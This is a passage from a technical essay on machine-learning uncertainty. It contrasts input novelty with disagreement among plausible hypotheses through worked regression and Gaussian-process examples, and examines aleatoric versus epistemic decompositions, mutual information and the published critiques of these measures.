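where σ² is the noise variance, τ² is the prior variance and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the hypotheses' predictions at an input x is then

v(x) = xᵀΛ⁻¹x.

A large v(x) means that hypotheses with similar support from the data give very different answers at x, so it is the regression counterpart of concept ambiguity.

For the 100 points, Λ has 1,001 on its diagonal and 1,000 elsewhere. It multiplies a vector such as (1,1), whose two features are equal, by 2,001, and leaves (1,−1) unchanged. The squared lengths of (1,1), (10,10) and (1,−1) are 2, 200 and 2, so the variances are 2/2,001, 200/2,001 and 2/1:

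| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Average prediction | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| (10,10) | 12.7 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| (1,−1) | 2 | 0.0 | 2 |

The new input (10,10) is farther from the training data than (1,−1), but the hypotheses disagree far more about (1,−1). The two features are equal at every training point, so the labels fix the sum of the weights almost exactly but give no information about their difference. The prediction at (10,10) is ten times the sum, while the prediction at (1,−1) is the difference, which still has its prior variance of 2 after 100 labels.

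Labelling (10,10) would lower the variance there from 0.1 to 0.05 and leave the variance at (1,−1) unchanged at 2. Labelling (1,−1) would lower the variance there from 2 to about 0.1 and move the average weights from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.98, 0.02), close to the rule that produced the labels.

The hypotheses don't agree perfectly at (10,10). The variance there is 100 times the variance at (1,1), so a threshold set at the training level would flag both new inputs. But for inputs with equal features, the variance doesn't reach 2 until about (45,45), roughly 62 units from the nearest training point.

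### When disagreement is a distance

The two signals conflict here only because we measured novelty by Euclidean distance. Park and Blei rewrite the variance as

v(x) = (σ²/N) · xᵀΣ⁻¹x, with Σ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)/N,

where N is the number of training points. Without the term in σ²/τ², Σ would be the covariance matrix of these training inputs, and xᵀΣ⁻¹x would be the squared Mahalanobis distance of x from their centre. The extra term, known as a regulariser, adds a little variance in every direction, 0.001 in this example. This keeps the distance finite in directions where the training inputs don't vary at all.

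By this regularised Mahalanobis distance, (1,1) is 1.0 from the centre, (10,10) is 10.0 and (1,−1) is 44.7. Squaring these distances and multiplying by σ²/N = 0.001 gives the variances in the table, so Mahalanobis distance ranks the three inputs in the same order as disagreement does. Like the cow on sand, (1,−1) is unusual only as a combination of features.

The formula for v(x) doesn't contain the labels. If all 100 labels were zeros or coin flips, the average predictions would change, but the variances would still be 0.001, 0.1 and 2. One could compute them before labelling any points, as with a novelty score. Statisticians call nearly the same quantity leverage. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) interprets leverage both as the distance of a new point from the centre of the training data and as the scaled variance of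 the prediction.

The identity holds well beyond this example. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for models that predict how atoms behave. It shows that the usual uncertainty formulas for linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks all have the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, and that the result is largely independent of the labels. For a neural network, the formula comes from approximating the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights, often using only the last layer. Labels still affect the neural network's result indirectly, because training on them shapes the features.

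Grasselli and colleagues report from numerical experiments that changing the regulariser's strength by several orders of magnitude hardly affects the uncertainty. That can't be true at (1,−1), where the disagreement comes entirely from the prior, so halving the prior variance would halve the disagreement.

In classification, the labels can matter more. When a customer accepts every tile above some size, the disputed tiles are those near the cut-off. If the cut-off moves from 0.4 to 0.7 metres, the disputed tiles change, even though the factory makes the same tiles.

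### The same points under another kernel

A Gaussian process replaces the pair of weights with a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The posterior variance at x is

s²(x) = k(x,x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x,

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and k_x contains those between x and each training input. Again there are no labels in the formula. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, point out that with a fixed kernel, the labels affect only the average prediction. Setting k(x,x′) = xᵀx′ gives the linear regression above.

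A more common kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. On the same 100 points, it gives a variance of 0.002 at (1,1), 0.96 at (1,−1) and 1.00 at (10,10). The hypotheses now disagree slightly more at (10,10) than at (1,−1), and ranking the inputs by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest training point. Since the data are the same, the change comes from the hypotheses. The linear ones all continue in a straight line to (10,10), whereas with this kernel the data barely constrain the function a few units away.

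*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) calls this property distance awareness and considers it ideal for OOD detection with few dimensions and few training points. It also notes that the variance stops growing far from the data. In the example, the variance levels off at 1, so inputs 12.7 and 1,000 units away get the same score.

Other priors don't track distance as well. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) used training points that formed two concentric rings. Uncertainty was higher in the empty centre and the gap between the rings with a distance-based kernel, but not with the priors implied by a standard type of neural network.

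A distance-based kernel is biased toward high variance near the edge of the space, where an input has training points on only one side. Bånkestad and colleagues placed 15 training points at random in a unit square 10,000 times, and the input with the highest variance tended to be at a corner. A learner that queried the input with the most disagreement would therefore keep querying corners, whatever function it was trying to learn.

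Labels can affect the variance if someone uses them to set the kernel. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the function depends largely on settings such as the length-scale, the distance over which the function's values stay related. In the example, raising the length-scale from 1 to 10 lowers the variance at (1,−1) from 0.96 to 0.02 and at (10,10) from 1.00 to 0.60. Programs usually choose the length-scale that best explains the labels.

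Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, study a model whose variance depends on the labels even when the kernel is fixed. It multiplies the Gaussian process variance by

(ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2),

where n is the number of labels, ν controls how often the model expects extreme values, and β measures how surprising the labels are under the kernel, with an expected value of n. If ν is 5 and 100 labels are twice as surprising as expected, the variance roughly doubles. But it doubles at every input, so the ranking stays the same.

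Some researchers want disagreement and novelty to coincide. Park and Blei propose that a network's variance should be high for inputs improbable in the training data and low for probable ones. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) likewise prefers methods whose variance is smallest near the training data and increases with distance. This is reasonable if a system needs a single warning, but a model that met either requirement using Euclidean distance would be more uncertain about (10,10) than about (1,−1), even with good reasons to think the relation is linear.

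### More data, less disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty, which the variance v(x) measures in one way, comes from not knowing the true rule, so more data can reduce it. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it the wrong tool for OOD detection. With unlimited training data, the posterior over the model's parameters shrinks to a single point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was in-distribution, no input would then be OOD. But a picture of a teapot is still OOD for a classifier trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks, however many pictures of those three classes it has seen.

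To illustrate the argument, they trained a linear layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained network to classify pictures as airplane, dog or truck. They put a prior over the layer's weights and approximated the posterior by a Gaussian. They scored each input by the probability of its top class, averaged over the posterior. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a model with a single set of weights.

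In the regression, the argument applies to some inputs but not others. Increasing the number of training points at (1,1) and (−1,−1) from 100 to 10,000 reduces the variance at (10,10) from 0.1 to 0.001, but the variance at (1,−1) is still 2. The posterior can't shrink in a direction in which the training inputs don't vary, just as another thousand cows on grass would eliminate none of the four rules.

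A little variation is enough to change this. Suppose the training points also scatter along the direction of (1,−1) with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the labels still equal the first feature. The variance at (1,−1) is then 0.18 with 100 points, 0.002 with 10,000 and 0.00002 with a million, while the input stays about 14 standard deviations from the centre. A measure of concept ambiguity should behave this way. Ten thousand slightly scattered points show that the label follows the first feature, so there is no reason to ask about (1,−1), even though it is unusual.

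A narrower hypothesis class has the same effect without more data. If the learner considers only rules that use the first feature, the variance at (1,−1) is 0.001 after the original 100 labels. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues more generally that epistemic uncertainty disappears both in and out of distribution once the data identify the true hypothesis, and that there is a trade-off between generalizing well and remaining uncertain about out-of-distribution data.

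Li and colleagues' argument is weaker if a detector only has to rank inputs. In a large training set with some scatter in every direction, adding data divides every v(x) by about the same factor, so the ranking barely changes. A detector that ranked inputs by v(x) would therefore do about as well with a million points as with 10,000. The score in their illustration also depends on how close an input is to the boundary between classes, and this accounts for more of the score as the variance shrinks. But a fixed threshold on v(x) does fail. A detector that flags inputs when v(x) exceeds the noise variance of 0.1 would flag (1,−1) with 100 scattered points and miss it with 10,000.

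### Four combinations

An input can be familiar or novel, and the hypotheses can agree or disagree about it. Familiarity depends on the representation, so the cow on sand appears twice:

| | Hypotheses agree | Hypotheses disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A cow on grass; a dog whose activations match those of cats | A cow on sand, with animal and ground scored separately; a tile right at the customer's cut-off |
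| Novel | A car in a new colour; a chest X-ray that every rule calls "camel" | A cow on sand, with animal and ground scored as a pair; a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place |

The rules agree about Armstrong's car in a new colour because of the other cars in the training set. If those cars came in many colours, a rule that relied on colour would have misclassified some of them and been ruled out. But if every training car was red and every training truck was blue, the rules would disagree about a green car. "Red things are cars" and "things that aren't blue are cars" fit the data equally well, but only the second classifies a green car as a car.

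Even a large change may leave only one sensible way to extend a concept. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, a concept that changed with relativity but is clearly continuous with the older one. He says that extrapolations in physics tend to be clear and unique, although physicists may have discarded alternatives along the way. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how many ways a concept can be extended.

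Agreement about a novel input can also be worthless, as with the X-ray. The linear hypotheses agree about (10,10) because they all assume a straight line. If the true relation levels off at 5, they are all wrong by about 5.

Inputs that are both familiar and disputed are rare when the near-optimal rules have low error, by the 2ε bound. Classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, but these photographs need not be disputed, because several well-fitting classifiers could all agree that two labels are equally likely.

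Errors are most dangerous when the input looks familiar and every hypothesis makes the same mistake. When the activations for dogs overlap with those for cats, as in Li and colleagues' network, neither a distance score nor disagreement detects the dogs. Hypotheses that differ only in the network's last layer all use those activations, so if they agree about cats, they will also agree that most dogs are cats. Both signals can also fail to fire under concept shift, when the correct rule changes but the inputs look the same.

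Combining the signals doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues added a confidence score to Mahalanobis distance. The addition helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

The regression has an even simpler case at (0,0), where every hypothesis predicts 0, so v(x) is 0. The Mahalanobis distance is also 0, because the point is the centre of the training inputs. But there are no training points there, and if the true relation is curved, the label could be 3. Park and Blei treat Bayesian linear regression as an example of good behaviour because its variance rises as the density of a Gaussian fitted to the inputs falls. Here that density is highest at (0,0), midway between the only two places with data.

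A wider hypothesis class can reveal the problem. If the learner adds an intercept (a constant in every prediction) and x₁² as a third feature, with the same prior on their weights, the variance at (0,0) rises from 0 to about 0.5, because the labels determine only the sum of the two new weights. Adding only the intercept or only x₁² would leave the variance close to 0. Linear rules already fit all 100 labels perfectly, so the learner has no evidence that it should add both.

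## Aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and mutual information

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds, and neither corresponds exactly to novelty or concept ambiguity. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so it remains even when the learner knows the true rule. Epistemic uncertainty, which v(x) measured in the regression, is the part that more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she puts the chance at 20 percent but has too little data to trust that estimate, her doubt about it is epistemic. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the distinction comes from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and Senge and colleagues brought it to machine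 learning in 2014.

### Splitting the entropy

The most common way to measure the two kinds uses entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable a label is. If a label is "cow" with probability p and "camel" otherwise, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when both labels are equally likely. Suppose a learner keeps several hypotheses, each weighted by how well the data support it. Hypothesis h gives the label "cow" a probability p_h(x), and the weighted average of these probabilities is p̄(x). Then

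H(p̄(x)) = E_h[H(p_h(x))] + I(y; h | x).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses. It represents aleatoric uncertainty because it is the uncertainty the learner expects to remain once it knows which hypothesis is true. The second term, the mutual information between the label y and the hypothesis h, represents epistemic uncertainty. On average, knowing the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the label by this amount, and seeing the label would reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis by the same amount. DivDis also uses mutual information, but between two heads' predictions across many photographs.

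With two equally weighted hypotheses, three photographs give these values in bits:

| Photograph | Probabilities of "cow" | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Cow and camel side by side | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow on grass | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The cow on sand and the picture of both animals have the same total uncertainty, but they should be handled differently. Labelling the cow on sand "cow" would raise the weight of the animal rule from 0.5 to 0.99. Labelling the picture of both animals would leave the weights unchanged, because both hypotheses give each label a probability of 0.5.

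Suppose both hypotheses give the chest X-ray a 0.01 probability of being a cow. Its total uncertainty is 0.08 and its mutual information is 0, the same as for the cow on grass. No term in the formula contains p(x), so the training inputs affect the result only through the weights of the hypotheses. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, make this point about linear classifiers, which can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from their boundary, however far the input is from the training data. For the customer who accepts every tile above some size, all the well-fitting rules might put the cut-off between 0.39 and 0.41 metres. They would all accept a tile 50 metres wide, so its mutual information would be 0.

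Mutual information depends on how many hypotheses disagree and how plausible they are, whereas A(x) is the largest gap between any two near-optimal rules. If 99 of 100 equally weighted hypotheses assign a photograph a probability of 0.99 and one assigns it 0.01, A(x) is 0.98, but the mutual information is only about 0.06 bits. A single variant of grue therefore has little effect on the mutual information.

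### Mutual information as expected regret

The mutual information can be understood as the learner's expected regret under log loss. A predictor's regret on an input is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability q to the label that occurred loses −log₂(q) bits. A learner that averages the two rules gives the cow on sand a 0.5 probability of being a cow, so it loses 1 bit whichever label occurs. If the animal rule is true, a predictor that knew this would lose 0.08 bits on average, so the learner's regret is 0.92 bits. The regret is the same if the background rule is true.

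Paplhám and colleagues state the general result. For a Bayesian learner, mutual information is the regret under log loss, averaged over the hypotheses according to their weights. Under squared loss, this average regret is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions, v(x) in the regression example. Under error rate, the expected regret for the cow on sand is 0.49, because a guess is wrong half the time and the true rule is wrong 1 percent of the time.

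The regret a learner expects under its beliefs can be far from the actual regret. With the 100 hypotheses, the expected regret is 0.06 bits, but if the one hypothesis that disagrees is right, the actual regret is about 5.5 bits. The gap can be even larger when no hypothesis is right. Suppose both rules give a shaggy Highland cow on a beach a 0.01 probability of being a cow. The mutual information, and so the expected regret, is 0, but if everyone would label the animal a cow, the actual regret is 6.6 bits.

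### Ignorance or conflict

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that such a measure should have and check whether mutual information has them, using as a test case a learner's belief about θ, the probability that a label is positive.

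Their main objection is that mutual information isn't highest for a learner that knows nothing, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be. Such a learner considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits of its uncertainty count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner gives equal weight to θ = 0 and θ = 1, although that learner knows that the label isn't random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance.

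This is an advantage for detecting concept ambiguity. The cow on sand resembles the case with two extremes, since the rules give contradictory answers, each with near certainty. A measure that peaked for a learner with no opinion would be less useful for finding such photographs.

The objection also conflicts with another property on the list, that epistemic uncertainty should rise when beliefs spread out around the same average. Moving all the weight from the whole interval to its two ends is a spread of this kind, so any measure that satisfies the strict form of this property must be higher for the two extremes than for complete ignorance.

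Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information also violates the spreading property, and Grünefeld and colleagues repeat the claim, but it seems to be mistaken. Spreading beliefs around the same average leaves the total entropy unchanged but lowers the average entropy of the hypotheses, because entropy is concave, so mutual information can only rise. The example given for the claim instead compares beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

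A third objection is that mutual information depends on where beliefs are centred, even when their spread is the same. Wimmer and colleagues compare a learner whose beliefs are uniform over θ from 0.3 to 0.7 with one whose beliefs are uniform from 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is small here. It is larger near certainty, where a uniform belief from 0.9 to 1 gives 0.0146 bits, about six times the 0.0024 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.55.

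Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain this dependence and consider it reasonable. With many labels and two classes, the mutual information is approximately

Var(p_h(x)) / (2p(1 − p)),

in units of about 1.44 bits, where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore counts for about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. If the outcome is nearly certain but the predictions vary, better knowledge would help a great deal. If the outcome is a coin flip, even perfect knowledge of p leaves almost all of the uncertainty. So whether the dependence is a flaw depends on whether one wants to measure doubt about the probability or the harm that this doubt does to predictions.

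### Does the sum make sense?

Wimmer and colleagues object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whichever measure is used. A learner with no data can't know how random the labels are, so its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty reflects its own ignorance. If total and epistemic uncertainty both began at the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total would leave an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the labels were very noisy. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true randomness.

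Their experiments show this problem in real networks. They trained classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of two image datasets. The randomness in the labels doesn't depend on how many images a network sees, but in three of four cases the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

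They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Uncertainty rose, as one would hope. With a method that fits a Gaussian around a single trained network's weights, the increase was almost entirely epistemic. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose, so the split between the two depended partly on the method.

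The division can also depend on which features the learner receives. If it sees only the ground, and cows and camels each stand on grass half the time, the animal's identity looks random. Once it sees the animal, most of that randomness disappears. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the division a "modeling convention" rather than a property of the data.

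### Other measures

One replacement uses variance instead of entropy. Grünefeld and colleagues use a version that works one label at a time:

Var(y) = E_h[p_h(1 − p_h)] + Var_h(p_h).

The average variance within each hypothesis represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between hypotheses represents epistemic uncertainty. For the cow on sand, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic. For the picture of both animals, all 0.25 is aleatoric. The variance between hypotheses doesn't change when beliefs shift without changing shape, which answers Wimmer and colleagues' third objection. Grünefeld and colleagues say that this decomposition also avoids the other violations, but it doesn't give complete ignorance the highest score. The variance between hypotheses is 0.083 when every θ is equally likely and 0.25 when the learner is split evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 1.

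In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the average prediction. Mutual information is the average divergence of each hypothesis from p̄(x), where divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. This treats the average as the true rule's prediction. For the cow on sand, the average is 0.5, which neither rule predicts. Schweighofer and colleagues instead average the divergence between every pair of hypotheses. This gives 3.2 bits for the cow on sand and is never lower than the mutual information. In their tests, it was better than mutual information at detecting unusual or misleading pictures in seven of eight comparisons. But it also measures conflict more than ignorance, and it has no upper limit. If the two rules predicted 0.999 and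 0.001, the score would rise to about 5 bits, although the learner's best prediction would still be 0.5.

A different approach is to have one network output its own uncertainty about θ, without keeping several hypotheses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that there seems to be no loss that gives a learner an incentive to report its uncertainty about its probabilities faithfully. An ordinary loss such as log loss gives this incentive only for the probabilities themselves. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent does best, on average, by reporting 70 percent. The table of photographs suggests why uncertainty about the probabilities is harder to learn. The predictions 0.99 and 0.01 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, and a single label is evidence only about that average,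 so it can't show how much the hypotheses differ.

### Where novelty belongs

The decomposition has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have had to decide how to classify novelty. One option is to count it as epistemic uncertainty and measure it by density. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey describes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti and colleagues, 2023), which uses the density of an input's features in a single network. This takes much less computing than training several networks, and the survey ranks the method among the best for OOD detection. The method also fits a common expectation, expressed by Kendall and Gal in 2017, that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs unlike the training data.

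But density is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty for some inputs if the term means doubt about the rule. The cow on sand has a high density in a network that represents only the ground, although the rules give it different labels. In the regression, (1,−1) was still far from the training data after 10,000 scattered points had left little to learn about it.

Some work adds a third kind, distributional uncertainty, which arises when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Malinin and Gales introduced it in 2018 with prior networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities. In principle, its shape can separate the cases. For two classes, a sharp peak at 0.5 means that the label is random. A flat distribution means that the network treats every value of the probability as equally likely, which would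 fit the X-ray, and weight piled up at both 0 and 1 would fit the cow on sand. These last two distributions both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the flat one and close to 1 bit for the other.

The network still has to learn when to give a flat output, and nothing in its labelled training data requires this. Prior networks learn it from examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they depend on how well those examples represent the inputs that arrive later, as the fitted detectors in Lee and Kang's experiments did. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists distributional uncertainty as one source of epistemic uncertainty rather than a separate kind, so even supporters of the concept disagree about how to classify it.

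Li and colleagues treat novelty as separate from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because their teapot stays out of distribution even when epistemic uncertainty has vanished. This seems the clearest option. Regret requires a correct label, or at least correct probabilities for the labels, and the X-ray has neither when the choices are "cow" and "camel". Novelty and disagreement among rules also respond to different data. A thousand unlabelled X-rays would make the next one familiar but leave every rule's weight unchanged. Labelling the cow on sand would nearly settle which rule is right, but adding that one photograph would hardly change the density of inputs.

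### Mistakes that every hypothesis shares

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is incomplete even without novel inputs. They start from a standard breakdown of a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Variance is how much predictions change across training runs with different data or random choices, and bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Common measures of epistemic uncertainty capture only the variance, although bias also comes from not knowing the true rule.

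The bias can end up in the aleatoric estimate. Suppose a network predicts both a value and the variance of the noise around it. If it predicts 5 where the true mean is 8 and the true noise variance is 0.1, its average squared error is 9.1. If it learns its noise estimate from these errors, that estimate will be about 9.1. If other networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the epistemic estimate is close to 0.

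Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a function of one variable that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. They trained an ensemble of networks with regularisation, which penalises complicated functions. On the left, the networks failed to follow the oscillations, and the ensemble's estimates showed considerable noise where there was almost none and little epistemic uncertainty. Labelling more points there would have helped, but the estimates implied that it wouldn't.

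They conclude that a learner cannot fully estimate its epistemic uncertainty, because it has no access to the truth and so cannot measure its own bias. That holds for estimates built only from the learner's own hypotheses. Someone who collected several labels for the same input could measure the noise directly and see that the errors were too large to be noise.

They also criticise ensembles for capturing only part of the variance. Training networks on the same data with different random seeds shows how much predictions vary with the training procedure, but not how much they vary with the choice of training examples. Jain and Bates agree, but are less worried about the missing variance. They gave the training examples random weights, retrained, and separated the effect of the weights from the effect of the seeds. In their experiments, the seeds accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty.

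Their theory assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true rule and that enough data would identify it. Mutual information then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels. The cow and camel photographs violate the second condition, and reweighting them never produces a cow on sand. If every seed also leads to the background rule, all the networks agree and both parts of the estimate are zero, although the true mutual information is 0.92.

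*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a bias term to the decomposition, alongside terms for variance and entropy. The bias term can account for shared mistakes, but computing it still requires a reference from outside the model.

### Uncertainty for a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that these two labels are used to cover too many ideas. Researchers want to know at least four different quantities: how unsure a model is, how much it would gain from more data, how accurate it is and how much the outcomes vary.

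One proposal starts from a decision and the loss that each action could cause. It defines the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the expected loss of the best action under those beliefs. This uncertainty is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is log loss.

Other losses can rank inputs differently. Suppose the cow and camel classifier controls a pasture gate, and the loss is 10 for letting a camel in and 1 for keeping a cow out. If the probability that the animal is a cow is 0.5, keeping the gate shut is best, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.91, opening the gate and keeping it shut both have an expected loss of about 0.9. The second case is therefore more uncertain for this decision, although its entropy is less than half that of the first.

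Epistemic uncertainty then becomes the amount by which the expected loss should fall after new data. This depends on which data will arrive and how the learner will update on them. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard mutual information as a possibly very inaccurate estimate of this reduction. In the cow and camel problem, the mutual information for the cow on sand is 0.92 bits. If all future photographs show animals on their usual ground, even unlimited data would not reduce the uncertainty. The 0.92 bits can disappear almost at once if labelled photographs of cows on sand start to arrive. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that mutual information can still be useful for choosing which examples to label.

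### Concepts with several successors

All of these measures assume that there is a true rule to find, but sometimes a concept splits and more than one of its successors could reasonably keep the old name. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview was temperature. Physicists now define it as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, while the study of how hot and cold things feel covers the other half of the everyday idea.

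Suppose a learner trains on pairs of objects, such as ice and hot tea, to judge whether the first is colder. Touch and a thermometer agree on every training pair. The learner then receives a metal spoon and a wooden spoon that have been in the same room all day. The metal spoon feels colder, but a thermometer shows no difference. If the "touch" rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the "thermometer" rule gives it 0.01, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the same as for the cow on sand.

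According to the entropy split, this uncertainty is almost entirely epistemic, so the learner should ask for a label. If it asks ten people and five say yes, both rules fit badly. A third hypothesis, that each answer is a coin flip, fits the ten labels about ten million times better than either rule. Once the learner adopts it, the mutual information falls to nearly zero and the full bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. But the people weren't answering at random, since each would probably give the same answer tomorrow and could explain which kind of temperature they meant.

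The uncertainty has therefore moved from one category to the other, though neither describes it. More observations could show what a thermometer reads or how the spoon feels, but not which of these "colder" means. A supervisor can decide that the system should use the thermometer, but the label would then record that decision rather than a fact about the word's meaning. The cow on sand is different if the supervisor already uses "cow" to mean the animal.

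A learner could sometimes notice this by recording who gave each label. If people disagree but each person is consistent across many pairs of objects, there are probably two concepts. If the same person's answers vary from day to day, noise is a better explanation. Data sets that keep only the proportion of people who chose each answer lose this information. Paplhám and colleagues, for example, measure regret against the distribution of answers from several people, so they would count a consistent difference in meaning as aleatoric uncertainty.

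We can resolve the problem for spoons by starting from the decision that the prediction will inform. To avoid burning someone's hand, the system should predict how an object will feel, and to control a boiler, it should predict the thermometer reading. Each purpose requires only one of the successor concepts, so only ordinary uncertainty remains.

This is harder when the concept is itself the goal. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the progress from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women. He describes it as a successful extension of a moral value, despite the apparent contradiction with what its writers originally meant. But he doesn't think there is a "true essence of human value" that such extensions approach, and he concludes that no theory guarantees they will succeed or fail. If a system's goal is something like fairness or happiness, the rival successors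 to that concept can be rival versions of the loss itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the loss should be, and mention a random loss as one option. Averaging over the rival versions would let the system act, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

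## Experiments that compare the signals on the same models

Hand-worked examples show that novelty and disagreement can conflict, but not how often they do in trained networks. To find out, a researcher has to compute several scores for the same networks and check each against a known answer. This is easy for novelty, because the researcher knows which images came from another collection. Doubt about the rule is harder to check, because most data sets give each photograph only one label, which can't show how far a network's probabilities are from the right ones.

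Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 90 percent of people call a picture a cat and the rest call it a dog, the researchers take 0.9 as the true probability of "cat" and can then compute a network's actual regret on that picture. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45 has a regret of 0.42 bits under log loss. Under error rate its regret is zero, because it still picks the more likely label.

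They also used eight image sets from the DCIC suite, which cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guessed the ages of faces. In the regret task, an uncertainty score ranks the test images, and the network answers only those with the lowest scores. The researchers average the regret on the answered images over every possible cut-off, then rescale the average so that 0 is the best possible ranking and 1 is a random one.

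### One problem, five selections

Before testing real networks, Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem in which they knew every relevant quantity, so they could compute the best score for each task exactly. The input is a number between 0.01 and 1. The true function oscillates quickly and the labels contain little noise when the input is small, while the function changes slowly and the labels are very noisy when it is large. Around 0.4, they cut the density of training inputs to as little as 2 percent of normal.

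The model is a Bayesian linear regression with 400 features, and the true function is one of its hypotheses. The researchers fitted it to 50 points and looked at which 20 percent of inputs each score would single out:

- For selective prediction, where the model declines to answer when its expected loss is high, the best score picks the noisy region.
- For the regret task, it picks inputs where the fitted curve is far from the true one, either because 50 points can't capture the oscillations or because noisy labels pulled the curve away.
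- For OOD detection, the likelihood ratio picks inputs where training data are sparse.
- For choosing which inputs to label, there are two scores, and one of them is mutual information.

The selections for selective prediction and regret shared about 40 percent of their inputs. Selective prediction shared at most 2 percent of its inputs with any of the other three selections, compared with 20 percent for two random selections. No other pair shared more than about half. Mutual information and the likelihood ratio therefore differed on roughly half of their choices or more, even though the formulas were exact and the hypothesis class contained the truth.

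One reason is that mutual information depends on noise, which the likelihood ratio ignores. Here mutual information equals ½·log(1 + v(x)/noise), where v(x) is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions and noise is the variance of the label noise. The same v(x) gives lower mutual information where labels are noisier. But the researchers deliberately put the three difficulties in different places, so the example shows how far the scores can diverge but not how far they usually do.

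### Fourteen methods, ranked by each task

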